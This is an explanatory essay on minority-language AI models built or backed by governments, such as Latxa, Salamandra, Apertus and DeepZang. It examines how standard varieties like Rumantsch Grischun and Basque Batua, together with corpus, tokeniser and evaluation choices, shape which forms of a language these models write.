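# Whose linguistic and cultural norms government-built minority language models encode

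## Minority languages, their varieties, and how a public language model is made

A minority language is one that a smaller or less powerful group speaks within a state, such as Basque in Spain, Romansh in Switzerland or Tibetan in China. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Companies train the best-known models mostly on English, but in the 2020s governments, public universities and a few companies close to the state have built models for smaller languages. Most minority languages have several forms, and each of these models has to write its language in a particular one.

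Romansh has six written forms. Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, print the sentence "I didn't say that" in all of them:

| Variety | "I didn't say that" |
|---|---|
| Rumantsch Grischun | Quai n'hai jau betg ditg. |
| Vallader | Quai nun haja dit. |
| Puter | Que nu d'heja dit. |
| Surmiran | Chegl vaia betg detg. |
| Sutsilvan | Quegl ve jou betga getg. |
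| Sursilvan | Quei hai jeu buca detg. |

The developers of a Swiss public language model have to choose which of Romansh's six written varieties it should write. Rumantsch Grischun has the best official claim, since the canton of Grisons and the federal government publish in it, and most Romansh text on the web is in it too. But it was constructed for governments and institutions, mostly from Sursilvan, Surmiran and Vallader, and most speakers have at best a passive knowledge of it, according to Vamvas and colleagues. At school and at work, Romansh speakers use the other five varieties, called "idioms", which are regional and have their own spelling and literature. About half of the 40,000 to 60,000 speakers use Sursilvan, and about 3% use Sutsilvan. A model that wrote only Rumantsch Grischun would therefore use a variety most of its readers would never write themselves, while writing only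 Sursilvan would leave out about half of all speakers.

### Some terms

A *variety* is any distinct form of a language, such as a regional dialect or a written standard. Linguists like the word because it doesn't rank one form above another. A *dialect* is a variety that belongs to a region or a social group. Tibetan has three major dialect groups (Ü-Tsang, Kham and Amdo), and Catalan has Central, Valencian and Balearic dialects, among others.

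A *standard variety* is the form of a language that grammars and dictionaries codify and that schools, offices and media uphold. Some languages have more than one. Norwegian, for example, has two official written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. Often the codifying is the job of a *language academy*, a body with official or customary authority to set spelling, grammar and vocabulary. Euskaltzaindia, the academy for Basque, laid the basis of the common written standard in 1968. Speakers do not always accept an academy's decisions.

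*Register* is the way language changes with situation and listener. A Basque speaker may address a stranger as *zu* and a close friend as *hi* without changing dialect. Variety and register vary independently, so a model can spell Vallader correctly and still sound too bureaucratic for casual conversation.

### The public projects and who pays for them

The HiTZ research centre at the public University of the Basque Country builds Latxa, the Basque model. Pérez, Etxaniz and colleagues (2025) write in *Latxa euskarazko hizkuntza-eredua* that the aim is to prove that good models are possible for a smaller language like Basque. Training the largest Latxa model on a single graphics processor would have taken 180 weeks. The team instead ran 256 processors at once on LEONARDO, a European public supercomputer in Italy, which would cut the time to about five days if the work divided perfectly.

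HiTZ presented the third version of Latxa on 18 November 2026. Goikoetxea (2026) reported the day before, in *Latxa 3k informazio eguneratua bilatu dezake eta testuak 21 hizkuntzatara itzul ditzake*, that it can look up current information and translate into 21 languages. The Basque newspaper Berria put the number of registered users at over 4,000 in its account of the launch, *Latxa 3*. Two weeks later, in *Zertarako nahi dugu Latxa?*, Aranberri Monasterio (2026) conceded that Latxa is in many respects no match for the newest ChatGPT or Claude. Basque text is scarce for everybody, and a university centre has far less money than a Silicon Valley company. Aranberri Monasterio still thinks the work is worthwhile, partly because Basque speakers should not always have to rely on Californian companies for a decent answer.

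The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which belongs to the Spanish state, the Catalan government and a Catalan university, built Salamandra, a family of language models that covers the languages of Spain and 30 other European languages. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes models with 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the largest of which was still in training when the report appeared. The Spanish government also runs ALIA, a wider programme for public AI resources with special attention to the country's languages. Its Galician work, at the University of Santiago and the Galician Language Institute, had received €3.4 million from the state by April 2026, according to Praza Pública's *O Estado garante máis fondos "para seguir apoiando unha intelixencia artificial en galego"* (2026). Spain's secretary of state for AI, María González Veracruz,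 promised more funding and asked the Galician government to contribute too, as every other region with its own language had done.

ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the national supercomputing centre CSCS lead the work on Apertus, the Swiss model, and all three are funded mainly by the federal government. The Swiss AI Initiative, the umbrella for the project, lists Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Swiss state, as a strategic partner. The first version came out in September 2025. Version 1.5 has been available since 24 July 2026, according to *Lia Rumantscha* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Persoenlich. Apertus had passed four million downloads after a year, but *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) found that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness.

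The Norwegian models come from several publicly funded bodies, mainly the National Library of Norway and the universities in Oslo and Trondheim. Norwegian is the majority language of Norway, but it is relevant here because users of Nynorsk, the less widely used of its two written standards, are in much the same position as a language minority.

DeepZang, a model for Tibetan, is an exception because a private company, Choknor, developed it. Choknor launched it in Lhasa in March 2026 and claims nearly 400,000 users. Upgrades due between October and December 2026 include better handling of dialects and an offline mode. Sixth Tone's *China's DeepZang AI Aims to Improve Tibetan Translation* (2026) names no public funder but does report looser ties to the state. The Tibetan branches of China Mobile and the People's Insurance Company of China, both under state control, signed agreements to promote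 the model, and local officials use it to draft reports in Tibetan. It is probably fair to call DeepZang "government-backed", but "government-built" would go beyond this evidence.

### How much governments spend, and why

*Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) ranks Spain as Europe's largest investor, in proportion to its budget, in language resources (the dictionaries, text collections and similar materials that developers train models on). In 2022 the Spanish government allocated €1 billion over five years to a plan for promoting the country's languages, after a €90 million project that began in 2015. Lithuania spends almost €10 million a year, Estonia spends close to €1 million, and Slovakia has put about €30,000 a year into its national corpus since 2002.

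Spread over five years, the Spanish plan comes to about €4 per inhabitant per year, not far above Lithuania's €3 or so. The plan also covers Spanish itself, which has hundreds of millions of speakers. The €3.4 million for Galician equals about a third of one percent of the plan's billion euros, though it may not have come from the same budget.

Sovereignty is the reason given most often for building public language models. The head of Serbia's e-government services announced a national model in January 2026 as an instrument of "state sovereignty". The Swiss AI Initiative advertises Apertus as a model for "Sovereign AI", and ALIA aims for a public and sovereign family of models. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) argue more concretely in *Apertus 1.5* that language models are becoming infrastructure, and that publicly built ones are the alternative to depending on a few providers. This argument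 concerns who controls a model. It doesn't help with choosing a variety, because a sovereign model could write Rumantsch Grischun or Vallader equally well.

Another stated reason is to support the languages themselves, which González Veracruz gave as a reason for the Galician money. There are also commercial motives. Kayser-Bril writes that the Spanish government explicitly wants to dominate AI services in Latin America, and that its attention to Basque, Galician, Valencian and Catalan may be a way to outdo independence-minded regional governments. The second point is a guess, and it fits the Galician case badly because the central government was asking Galicia to join in and pay.

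Choknor's stated aims for DeepZang differ in that they extend to what the model tells people. The company's founder wants Tibetan speakers to benefit from AI "on an equal footing". The company has also said that the model could promote integration among ethnic groups, keep information in Tibetan accurate, and help maintain stability and security in the long run.

### From collected text to chatbot

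At each step in making a model, someone makes a choice that can favour one form of the language, or one outlook, over another.

**Corpus.** Engineers first collect text, mostly from the web and usually through Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. The *Salamandra Technical Report* explains that Common Crawl's crawler favours pages that many other sites link to, and usually captures the default version of a multilingual site, which tends to be English. The engineers then filter the text. For its hand-picked sources, the Barcelona team ran a program that identifies the language of each sentence, and assigned each document to the language that makes up more than half of its characters. The team also scored each document's quality from 0 to 1 and normally kept only those above 0.8. A quality filter like this reflects a judgment about what good text looks like. If a language identifier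 has seen only the standard variety, it may well mistake a dialect for a neighbouring language, and the text is lost before training starts. The engineers also decide how often to repeat each language. Salamandra's training went through the Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish text twice, to keep larger languages from dominating.

Before a model processes text, a **tokeniser** cuts it into pieces called tokens, which can be smaller than a word. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a set size (256,000 in Salamandra's case). Frequent spellings therefore end up as one or two tokens and rare spellings as many. If a word takes two tokens in the standard spelling and four in a dialect spelling, the dialect spelling takes twice as much computation to process and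 fills twice as much of the model's limited working space.

The text sample from which the tokeniser gets its counts matters most. The Barcelona team used equal amounts for every language, about 93 million words each, rather than a random sample of the corpus. As a result, Basque needed far fewer tokens per word, while English and Spanish needed slightly more. Galician did worse because it is so close to Portuguese that it had been benefiting from the larger Portuguese share. The team balanced the sample only between languages, so the tokeniser still favours the most common spelling within Catalan or Basque.

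**Pretraining.** This is the expensive part. The model gets a stretch of text and has to predict the next token, over and over, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the average error

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where T is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The formula has no term for correctness. It rewards matching the corpus. If seven texts in ten use one spelling in some context and three use another, the best the model can do is to assign probabilities of about 0.7 and 0.3. A chatbot that always picks the likeliest token will then write the first spelling every time, so a 70% majority in the corpus turns into 100% of the output. Most chatbots add some randomness, which softens the effect, at the risk of mixing two varieties in one sentence.

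A public project can pretrain a model from scratch or adapt an existing "backbone" model by continuing its training on text in the target language. Salamandra and the first Apertus were trained from scratch. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, about 40% of them outside English. The first Latxa models were adapted from Llama 2, a mostly English model by the American company Meta. Cost explains much of the choice between the two methods. Salamandra's middle-sized model took 49 days to train on up to 512 processors, roughly twenty times the processor time of the largest Latxa, although this comparison is rough because the chips differed. The drawback of adaptation is that the new model inherits its backbone's tendencies, and a few billion words of Basque will not necessarily remove them.

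After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions, so engineers train it on pairs of requests and answers. This stage is called instruction tuning, and whoever writes the answers determines the tone of the model's replies. For Apertus 1.5 it used about 3.7 million examples. To teach the model to tell the Romansh varieties apart, Xu and colleagues machine-translated existing Romansh texts into German and trained the model to translate them back. They used 5,000 examples for each of the six varieties. Giving Sutsilvan, with 3% of speakers, as many examples as Sursilvan, with half, was a decision about fairness between valleys.

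In another part of the same mixture, three models, one from the American company OpenAI and two from the Chinese companies MiniMax and Alibaba, generated the answers in about 286,000 conversations in languages other than English. A sovereign model can therefore learn its conversational style from foreign models.

The next stage is **preference alignment**, in which people or a judge model compare several answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The judge's choices depend on its instructions. For the smaller Apertus 1.5 model, the project adds a round of training towards its own published charter. Much of a model's behaviour on disputed or dangerous requests comes from this stage. The original Salamandra models did not go through it, and their developers left it for future work, so any values those models express come from the corpus and the instruction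 data.

Engineers test versions of a model and keep the one that scores better, so a norm in the test can end up in the model. A common score for translation, BLEU, counts how many words and short word sequences match a reference translation. In the table at the start of this section, if the reference is the Rumantsch Grischun sentence, a perfect Vallader translation matches it in only one word, "Quai", and scores close to zero. One of the two test sets that Vamvas and colleagues use, BOUQuET, exists only in Rumantsch Grischun. Anyone who chose a model by that test alone would favor the official variety, perhaps without noticing.

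### Three questions that people run together

People often ask whether a model "speaks" Basque or Catalan, and the question hides at least three others.

One question is whether a model works in the language at all. Softcatalà, an association that promotes Catalan in software, tested 19 models for their performance in Catalan and recommended a free one that people can run at home (Noguera Martínez, *Ni GPT ni Claude*, July 2026). For many languages, whether a model works is the only thing anyone has measured.

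Another question is which form of the language a model produces. A model can work in a language and still produce the wrong variety. General-purpose models translate all six Romansh varieties into German quite well, but tend to mix them up when translating from German. Someone in the Vallader-speaking valleys who asks for a letter to the school and gets it in Rumantsch Grischun still has to rewrite it.

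A model's fluency and correct spelling don't show whose values its answers express. DeepZang's training data includes more than 30,500 hours of speech from all three Tibetan dialect groups, so the model may well come to handle Kham or Amdo better than any foreign model. But when Choknor promises accurate information in Tibetan, an Amdo speaker would also want to know who decides what counts as accurate.

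## How standard languages are made and why speakers contest them

Developers who want a model to write correct Basque or Irish adopt a standard made earlier, often within living memory, mostly by linguists, translators, teachers and civil servants. In many minority languages, some speakers still object to the standard, and in at least one case they got their parliament to back down.

### Haugen's four steps

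In *Dialect, Language, Nation* (1966), the Norwegian-American linguist Einar Haugen named four tasks in turning a dialect into a standard language: selecting a norm, codifying its form, extending its functions, and getting the community to accept it. Linguists still often describe the process in these terms.

**Selection** means deciding which variety, or which mixture of varieties, everyone will write. Haugen argued that choosing one group's speech gives its members prestige and "a headstart in the race for power and position". Where a society already has an elite, the elite's speech nearly always becomes the standard. Where the groups are regional and roughly equal, those whose speech isn't chosen will resist, usually more strongly when the dialects differ more. Solidarity also matters, because people who feel strongly united will accept large differences that a divided group would not,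 and a divided group will object even to small ones.

If no central dialect can serve as a compromise, planners may have to construct a standard. They can reconstruct a common ancestor of the dialects, draw on respected old texts, or choose the most widely used forms. Haugen warned that these methods can easily conflict, as they did in the Basque debates. The writer Federico Krutwig wanted a literary language modelled on the Basque of a Renaissance Bible translator, while the academy built mainly on the central dialects. But the academy didn't always choose the most widely used forms. Standard Basque requires everyone to write the letter *h*, which only the northeastern dialects pronounce, and opponents complained that people would have to relearn their own vocabulary by rote.

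**Codification** is the writing of spelling rules, grammars and dictionaries. Haugen defined its goal as minimal variation in form. Ideally, each word has one spelling and one pronunciation, and each meaning has one word, so that differences in the language itself cannot cause misunderstanding. No living language reaches this ideal, because each generation changes the norm a little.

**Elaboration** has the opposite goal, maximal variation in function. A village dialect is adequate for the village, but a language of state also needs words for tax law and physics. Haugen cited the linguist Heinz Kloss, who thought that new written languages tend to start with jokes and folklore, go on to poetry and then stories, and reach the crucial stage only with serious expository prose. Technical writing and government come last. Codification can get in the way if the rules are so rigid that only a few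 people bother to learn them, because the language then becomes fit only for formal occasions, as Latin did.

**Acceptance** of a standard language depends largely on what people gain from learning it. A government can offer jobs, a church can offer rewards in the afterlife, and a nation can offer membership. A standard that brings none of these may go unused for centuries.

Haugen was writing about nations, but Costa, de Korne and Lane (2017) argue in the introduction to *Standardizing Minority Languages* that minority standards face different conditions. The makers of national standards built them together with the state, whereas the makers of minority standards work inside a state that already ranks their language low. They also work in public view. Hardly anyone who writes French knows who settled its spelling, so the rules seem natural, but a Romansh speaker over fifty can remember a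 time before Rumantsch Grischun existed. The makers of national standards expected citizens to become monolingual, but speakers of minority languages are usually bilingual and can write in the language of the state if they dislike the new standard.

### Anonymity and authenticity

*Standard language ideology* is the belief that one uniform variety is the best or only correct form of a language. In the closing chapter of *Standardizing Minority Languages*, edited by Lane, Costa and De Korne, the anthropologist Susan Gal describes how schools, state offices and the media teach even people who never use a standard to respect it.

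According to Gal, people outside societies with standard languages rarely judge speech as correct or incorrect, and instead ask whether it suits the occasion. In nineteenth-century Macedonia, people were supposed to write official papers in Ottoman Turkish, worship in Greek or Church Slavonic, and do business at the market in Bulgarian or Greek. Costa and colleagues trace the modern belief in correct speech to European philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries who wanted a language of science and public debate free from marks of region and class. In 1752 David Hume condemned fellow Scots' use of Scottish expressions as unfit for polite conversation.

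Gal builds on the anthropologist Kathryn Woolard's distinction between two sources of a language's authority, *anonymity* and *authenticity*. A language has anonymity when it seems to belong to everybody because it belongs to nobody in particular. Standard French, for example, does not sound like any one town, and most people have forgotten that it began as the speech of particular people in a particular place. Authenticity comes from belonging to a certain people and place, as a Breton dialect does, and an outsider who learns such a dialect may come across as a fake. Gal connects anonymity with Enlightenment thinkers such as John Locke, who wanted words to be reliable instruments of reason, and authenticity with Johann Gottfried Herder and the Romantics, who thought a language expressed the spirit of a people.

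A minority standard has to seem authentic, so that speakers love it as their own, and also neutral, so that it can serve all of them. Campaigners argue from authenticity when they ask the state for schools and broadcasters in Basque because it is the language of the Basques. But a language for everybody's schools and courts must not sound as if it belongs to one valley, so the campaigners create a form that no valley speaks. Costa and colleagues note that such a standard can end up with neither kind of authority. Rumantsch Grischun is an obvious candidate, since it is less useful than German and less dear to a speaker from Disentis than Sursilvan, the regional variety.

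Standardizing a minority language can also reproduce the old hierarchy on a smaller scale, within the language itself, which Gal calls "fractal recursivity." Spanish was once the public language and Basque the language of home. When Basque acquires a standard, the standard becomes the public language and the dialects the language of home. In Bolivia, the staff of an Aymara radio station avoid Spanish loanwords and correct their own grammar and other people's. Their work gives Aymara a public voice, but a farmer's ordinary Aymara, which already ranked below Spanish, now ranks below radio Aymara as well, which Gal calls double stigma.

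### The argument for a single standard

Supporters of a single standard know most of this and still think the price worth paying. Gross (1999), in *Rumantsch Grischun*, gives the Romansh version of their case. Until 1982 Romansh had no written form for the whole language. A common form would allow Romansh to be present in all areas of life, and people had felt the lack of one since the eighteenth century. The general argument has three premises:

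1. Schools and public offices need a shared written form.
2. A small language cannot afford to maintain several.
3. Speakers will come to accept the shared form, even if they dislike it at first.

If all of these are true, a community should pick one standard and stick with it.

### Do schools and offices need a shared written form?

In 1958 the translation section of the Irish government introduced an official written standard for Irish, An Caighdeán Oifigiúil, for its own internal use. The Department of Education then adopted it, and it soon became the dominant form for nearly everything official (Lonergan, Qian and colleagues, 2023, *Towards spoken dialect identification of Irish*). The standard matches no spoken variety. Irish has three main dialects, those of Ulster, Connacht and Munster, and they differ even in ordinary greetings. "How are you?" is roughly *Cad é mar atá tú?* in Ulster,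 *Cén chaoi a bhfuil tú?* in Connacht and *Conas atá tú?* in Munster.

The Irish standard did what the translators wanted, but it never produced a standard way of speaking. Lonergan and colleagues still treat the three dialects as separate targets for speech recognition. So a common written form doesn't require a common spoken one, and it doesn't cause the loss of spoken differences that some reformers hope for and some dialect speakers fear.

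The Basque case supports the premise more strongly. The linguist Koldo Zuazo says that before there was a standard, Basque speakers had to turn to Spanish or French to discuss modern subjects or their work. He is credible on this point because he defends the dialects, especially his own, which is spoken in Bizkaia in the west.

Government offices need a single written form of Romansh more than schools in Grisons do. The Zurich linguist Heinrich Schmid created one, Rumantsch Grischun, in 1982 for the Lia Rumantscha, the umbrella organisation for promoting Romansh. Its use by the federal and cantonal administrations has caused little trouble, because a law must have one official wording and few people read laws unless they have to. Its use in schools has been extremely controversial. Pupils at a school in the Lower Engadine need a shared written form, but that can be Vallader, and a school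 in the Surselva can teach children to read in a different one.

Even official use is somewhat controversial. In 2001 the canton of Grisons voted on whether Rumantsch Grischun should replace the two idioms used on its voting papers. Swissinfo, the international service of the Swiss broadcaster, reports that most voters in the canton said yes but that Romansh municipalities rejected it. German speakers, who would not need the Romansh ballots, are the majority in Grisons and tend to like the unified language more than Romansh speakers do. One critic quoted there, Bisaz, doubts that a canton-wide vote was a legitimate way to settle the matter.

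The premise therefore holds much better for offices than for primary schools. It is stronger again at universities, where a textbook in Sutsilvan would have almost no readers.

### Can a small language afford several written forms?

Five idioms require five editions of every schoolbook. Sutsilvan has roughly 1,200 to 1,800 speakers, only a fraction of them of school age, so a reading book for eight-year-olds might have a few dozen users a year. This helps explain why a parliament would want to print one book instead.

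The parliament of Grisons voted in 2003 to produce schoolbooks only in Rumantsch Grischun. The first schools began teaching children to read and write in it in the 2007/08 school year, in Val Müstair, Surmeir, and the municipalities of Trin, Laax and Falera. People in the valleys then protested, and an association called Pro Idioms collected signatures for a return to the idioms. In 2011 the parliament gave way and allowed schoolbooks in the idioms again. Some municipalities announced that they would return to their idiom, while others, such as Laax, decided to keep Rumantsch Grischun, according to Swissinfo's *Romansh dialects carry the day in Graubünden*.

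Grisons could afford several written forms, but it is a small canton in a very rich country, and the federal government helps to pay for Romansh. Cornish gives an idea of what happens without that money. A Cornish teacher writing for MEITS, a British research project on multilingualism, used a less common variety in class. The only textbooks in that variety had an outdated spelling, so the teacher rewrote all the materials. Another teacher of the same variety found that other learners told the teacher's students their Cornish was wrong.

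According to Swissinfo, a study by the Centre for Democracy Aarau, commissioned by the Swiss federal government, found that Rumantsch Grischun, the single Romansh standard, had created new problems in education, including teachers losing their knowledge of the regional idioms. A school that later wants to return to an idiom such as Surmiran needs teachers who can still write it.

A small language can have several written forms if somebody is willing to pay for them, as is the case for Romansh. For many smaller or poorer languages, the supporters of a single standard are probably right.

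### Do speakers come to accept it?

The founders of the Basque academy gave it the task of standardising the language in 1918, but the Spanish Civil War and Franco's dictatorship interrupted the work for decades. A common spelling won acceptance only in 1964. In 1968 the academy voted to standardise the grammar too, and gave the job to the linguist Koldo Mitxelena. A proposal for verb conjugation followed in 1973. The result, Euskara Batua or "unified Basque", drew heavily on the central dialects but was an amalgam, and two historians of the process write that it "was nobody's spoken language".

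There were good reasons to base standard Basque on the central dialect. It had prestige, and speakers from other areas find the dialects of the far west and far east hard to follow. Zuazo adds that the central province of Gipuzkoa had no single powerful city, whereas its neighbours had big cities where people mostly spoke Spanish or French. Zuazo defends a different dialect but still calls the choice fair and sensible.

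The new rules set off years of argument, which was especially bitter in Bizkaia. Batua still became the usual language of Basque schools, media and administration by the early 1980s, and almost all Basque texts today are written in it. People still speak the dialects. One man who had learned Basque at a language school told researchers that Batua was "shocking" to people's ears in his valley, Arratia in Bizkaia, and that he had to learn the Basque spoken on the street from friends.

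Rumantsch Grischun has had a much harder time. *Rumantsch Grischun als Sündenbock?* ("Rumantsch Grischun as a scapegoat?", Etter 2010) opens with contradictory objections from Romansh voices. One says that the standard is killing their idiom. Some accept it, but not if it is introduced from the top down, while others accept it, but not from the bottom up. Another objects to it in a place where nobody speaks the local idiom any more, because it would disturb the German.

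The research suggests, however, that dislike of Rumantsch Grischun is real and widespread. Swissinfo's *Romansh speakers remain rooted in their culture* reports that a majority of speakers rejected the standard in a Swiss National Science Foundation study covering the Surselva and the Lower Engadine. An overwhelming majority of those surveyed in the Aarau study regarded it as a failed attempt to bridge the idioms, according to Swissinfo.

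What explains the difference between the two languages? I would put most weight on what each standard replaced.

Three of the five Romansh idioms have been written for centuries, as Coray notes in *Rätoromanische Sprachbiographien*, and parents had learned to read in them before Rumantsch Grischun was introduced to replace them. Basque dialects, by contrast, had a modest literature, much of it religious, and few people had gone to school in any of them, so Batua mostly replaced Spanish.

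The two standards also had different backers. Batua spread through a popular movement of Basque-language schools and cheap night classes, whose organisers went from town to town recruiting local people as teachers. In their chapter of Lane and colleagues' book, Jacqueline Urla and three colleagues think this is one reason people took to it. Rumantsch Grischun reached the schools through a vote in a parliament where most members represent German speakers.

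Time may also matter. Batua has been in schools for about half a century, while Rumantsch Grischun had only four years before the parliament changed course. During that time the canton had researchers in Fribourg test reading, writing and speaking in the pioneer schools and in comparison classes that used an idiom. When Kanton Graubünden announced the *Evaluation des Projektes „Rumantsch Grischun in der Schule“* (2011), it called the evaluation a provisional interim assessment. Nobody knows how a whole generation schooled in Rumantsch Grischun would have felt about it. Those who expect speakers to eventually accept a standard language can fairly say that the experiment ended early, but speakers had the right to end it.

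### Valencian, Quechua and Corsican

Speakers sometimes agree that they need a standard but disagree about whose it should be. Valencian, for example, has two competing standards. The Norms of Castelló, from 1932, treat Valencian as a variety of Catalan. The Norms of El Puig, from around 1980, treat it as a separate language and use spellings that distinguish it from Catalan, such as *chiquet* ("child") instead of the Castelló spelling *xiquet*. Each standard has its own academy, but only the Valencian Academy of the Language has official status. It follows the Castelló tradition and tacitly accepts that Valencian and Catalan are the same language.

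Either norm would work for a school or a tax form, so the practical need for a standard is no reason to prefer one over the other. The dispute is about whether Valencians belong with the Catalans. Some scholars consider the steady replacement of Valencian by Spanish a larger problem.

The Quechua dispute in Peru is over whether to write the letters *e* and *o*. Southern Quechua has three vowels that distinguish native words, *a*, *i* and *u*. Next to the consonant *q*, which speakers pronounce far back in the mouth, *i* sounds more like *e* and *u* more like *o*. The word for "lake" can therefore be written *qucha* or *qocha*. Peru adopted an official alphabet with five vowels in 1975 and switched to three in 1985.

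Most linguists favour writing Quechua with three vowels, because the extra letters add no information and a more abstract spelling suits more dialects. The Quechua academy in Cusco insists on five. Its members write what they hear, and people who first learned to read in Spanish find five vowels easier. The academy also claims special authority for the speech of Cusco, the old Inca capital. In Woolard's terms, the linguists offer anonymity and the academy authenticity, and phonetic evidence cannot settle which of these a spelling should have.

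Gal reports a similar disagreement between experts and speakers in Guatemala over which Mayan varieties count as separate languages. Western linguists relied on structural similarities, while the native speakers they had trained as linguists drew the lines along old hostilities between settlements.

Corsican scholars tried to avoid choosing a single standard. In the 1980s the sociolinguist Jean-Baptiste Marcellesi proposed treating Corsican as a "polynomic" language, one whose speakers regard it as a single language while accepting several norms as equally good. "Beautiful" is *bellu* in the north and *beddu* in the south, and on this view a teacher should accept either. Corsican writers can follow the same rules for matching letters to sounds and still write different regional forms.

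This answers the complaint that a standard must demote somebody's dialect, but some practical problems remain. A textbook still has to print one form on each page, and a child will notice which form appears most often. But the idea can work where people set modest rules. According to Gal, young people at a song competition in the Mexican highlands of Oaxaca submit written lyrics in their indigenous language, and the organisers accept any spelling that is consistent within the text.

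### Native speakers and new speakers

A *new speaker* is someone who learned a minority language at school or as an adult rather than at home. By about 2011, new speakers outnumbered native speakers among people aged 16 to 24 in the Basque Autonomous Community, the Spanish region with the strongest support for Basque. Most of these new speakers learned Batua.

A common worry is that a standard makes native speakers feel their own speech is wrong. The MEITS writer imagines a learner who takes up a language to talk with a grandparent. The learner is ashamed of not speaking the "authentic" language, and the grandparent is embarrassed because official sources seem to treat the family dialect as incorrect. Something similar happened with Basque. For some time after Batua was introduced, native speakers who had never learned to read Basque wondered whether their own speech was corrupt. As late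 as 2005, the linguist William Haddican wrote that dialect speakers often view Batua as more "correct" than their dialect.

Urla and colleagues found nearly the reverse. In 2011 and 2012 they held nine focus groups and nine individual interviews with 74 new speakers aged 18 to 56, all able to hold a conversation in Basque. None disputed that Basque needs a standard, and they knew that it gave access to jobs in teaching, the media and local government, but none called it more correct than the dialects. Many wanted to learn a dialect, including one student from the mostly Spanish-speaking outskirts of Bilbao who wished to speak "a Basque from somewhere".

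Whether new speakers managed to learn a local variety of Basque depended largely on where they lived. Overall, 46% said they could speak one, including 84% in places where at least 60% of people speak Basque, 67% where 30 to 60% do, and only 8% where fewer than 30% do. People in the last group depend on the standard because nobody around them speaks another variety of Basque, and some felt unable to chat informally. A schoolteacher who had picked up the dialect of Gernika was "happy and proud" when locals refused to believe that he was a new speaker. Native speakers in two further groups in 2013 did not rank Batua above their dialects either, and they praised learners who spoke the local way.

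The groups were small, and the new speakers in them had all succeeded in learning Basque, so the groups would not have included people whom the standard had put off learning it. But the researchers had not planned to study attitudes to Batua. Participants raised the subject themselves, which makes it less likely that they were saying what they thought someone wanted to hear.

The findings bear on a scholarly disagreement over whether a standard must stigmatise other forms. Gal had argued earlier that every standard creates stigmatised forms among the people it was supposed to help. Urla and colleagues accept that every standard creates a non-standard, but deny that people must look down on it. They credit the movement's democratic habits. The academy's president took care to explain in plain language that Batua was not a better Basque, and Basque comedians later made fun of its early zealots.

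Urla and colleagues also take seriously a less flattering explanation. Spanish still dominates business and banking, so Batua may lack prestige because it doesn't lead to the best jobs. If that is the main reason, a more successful Batua would start to lower the status of the dialects. The Basque evidence cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because the democratic movement and the limited job market have existed at the same time.

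### "Without a standard, the dominant language wins"

Defenders of a standard answer most of these complaints by arguing that the real threat to a dialect is Spanish or German, and that a language without a common form will lose speakers to one that has it. The decline of Romansh gives them reason to worry. Most people in Grisons spoke it in the first half of the nineteenth century, and about a fifth do now, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland's smallest national language struggles for survival*.

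Coray interviewed 31 Romansh speakers without a university background, from one municipality in the Surselva and one in the Lower Engadine. All 30 who gave a second interview called Romansh an important part of themselves, but only 11 said they always stick to Romansh when they meet someone who speaks a different idiom. Practically all Romansh speakers know German well, so it is the obvious language to switch to. In that sense, German is already the common language for speakers of different idioms.

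This is good evidence that the lack of a common form causes problems, but weaker evidence that creating one solves them. Swissinfo reports that the Aarau researchers found Romansh speakers also prefer German to Rumantsch Grischun. A standard that people will not use does not keep German out, and it may even help German spread if it weakens the teaching of the idioms.

Basque is the best case for defenders of standard languages. When Franco died in 1975, barely a quarter of the population of what is now the Basque Autonomous Community spoke Basque. By 2011, 36.4% spoke it and another 19.3% understood it well without speaking it. Few, if any, other minority languages in western Europe have recovered on that scale. But Batua, the standard form of Basque, came into use during the same decades as self-government, Basque-language schooling and public funding, so the recovery cannot be credited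 to the standard alone.

The same Batua is available across the border in the French Basque Country, where Basque has no official status and its use in education lags far behind French. This suggests that a standard achieves little without schools and laws behind it. Defenders of the standard can answer that schools in Spain still needed textbooks, and that somebody had to decide which Basque to print in them.

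## Which texts train the model and which are filtered out

A model can learn only the forms of a language that people have written down and developers can collect. Speakers of a minority language usually read and write the language of the state as well, and many write little in their own. Much of the available text therefore comes from people with a professional or political reason to write in the minority language, such as journalists, translators, civil servants and Wikipedia volunteers, nearly all of whom use the standard variety.

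### Where the text comes from

The largest corpus of standard Basque, which was used to train the first Latxa models, has 1.22 billion words. *BERnaT* (Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, 2025) lists its sources. A little over three-fifths of the corpus comes from general web crawls, and nearly all the rest comes from news sites, a daily newspaper and Wikipedia. Literary books contribute 3 million words, or about 0.25%.

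Irish seems to depend more on translation. *Low-resource speech recognition and dialect identification of Irish in a multi-task framework* (Lonergan, Qian and colleagues, 2024) uses text from two web collections. The larger has 63 million words and consists of the Irish halves of paired Irish and English texts, most of which were presumably translated from English. The two collections overlapped and contained a lot of unusable text, so cleaning removed almost half of the total, leaving 58 million words.

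Past language policy explains much of this supply. A state needs a consistent written language to announce its decisions, as Kayser-Bril points out, and its schools then teach that language to everyone. In *Versteasch du mi?*, Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026) take up the linguist Britta Schneider's argument that mass schooling and the idea of a standard language produced the uniform text that language models depend on.

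Languages that states kept out of schools and offices never acquired a large supply of written text. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) describes this in former colonies, where the official European language is often the only way into the legislature, the courts and the education system. Widely spoken local languages are therefore little used in formal writing and have little text online. Basque was first excluded and later promoted. Its promotion came with a new standard, Batua, so people have written the most Basque in the decades since that standard was introduced.

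Standardisation has made dialects harder to identify in Irish texts. Lonergan and colleagues needed writing whose grammar and vocabulary still clearly showed its dialect, so they used a historical corpus of 4.5 million words from 1900 to 1950, before the state introduced its written standard. Irish corpora generally have no dialect labels.

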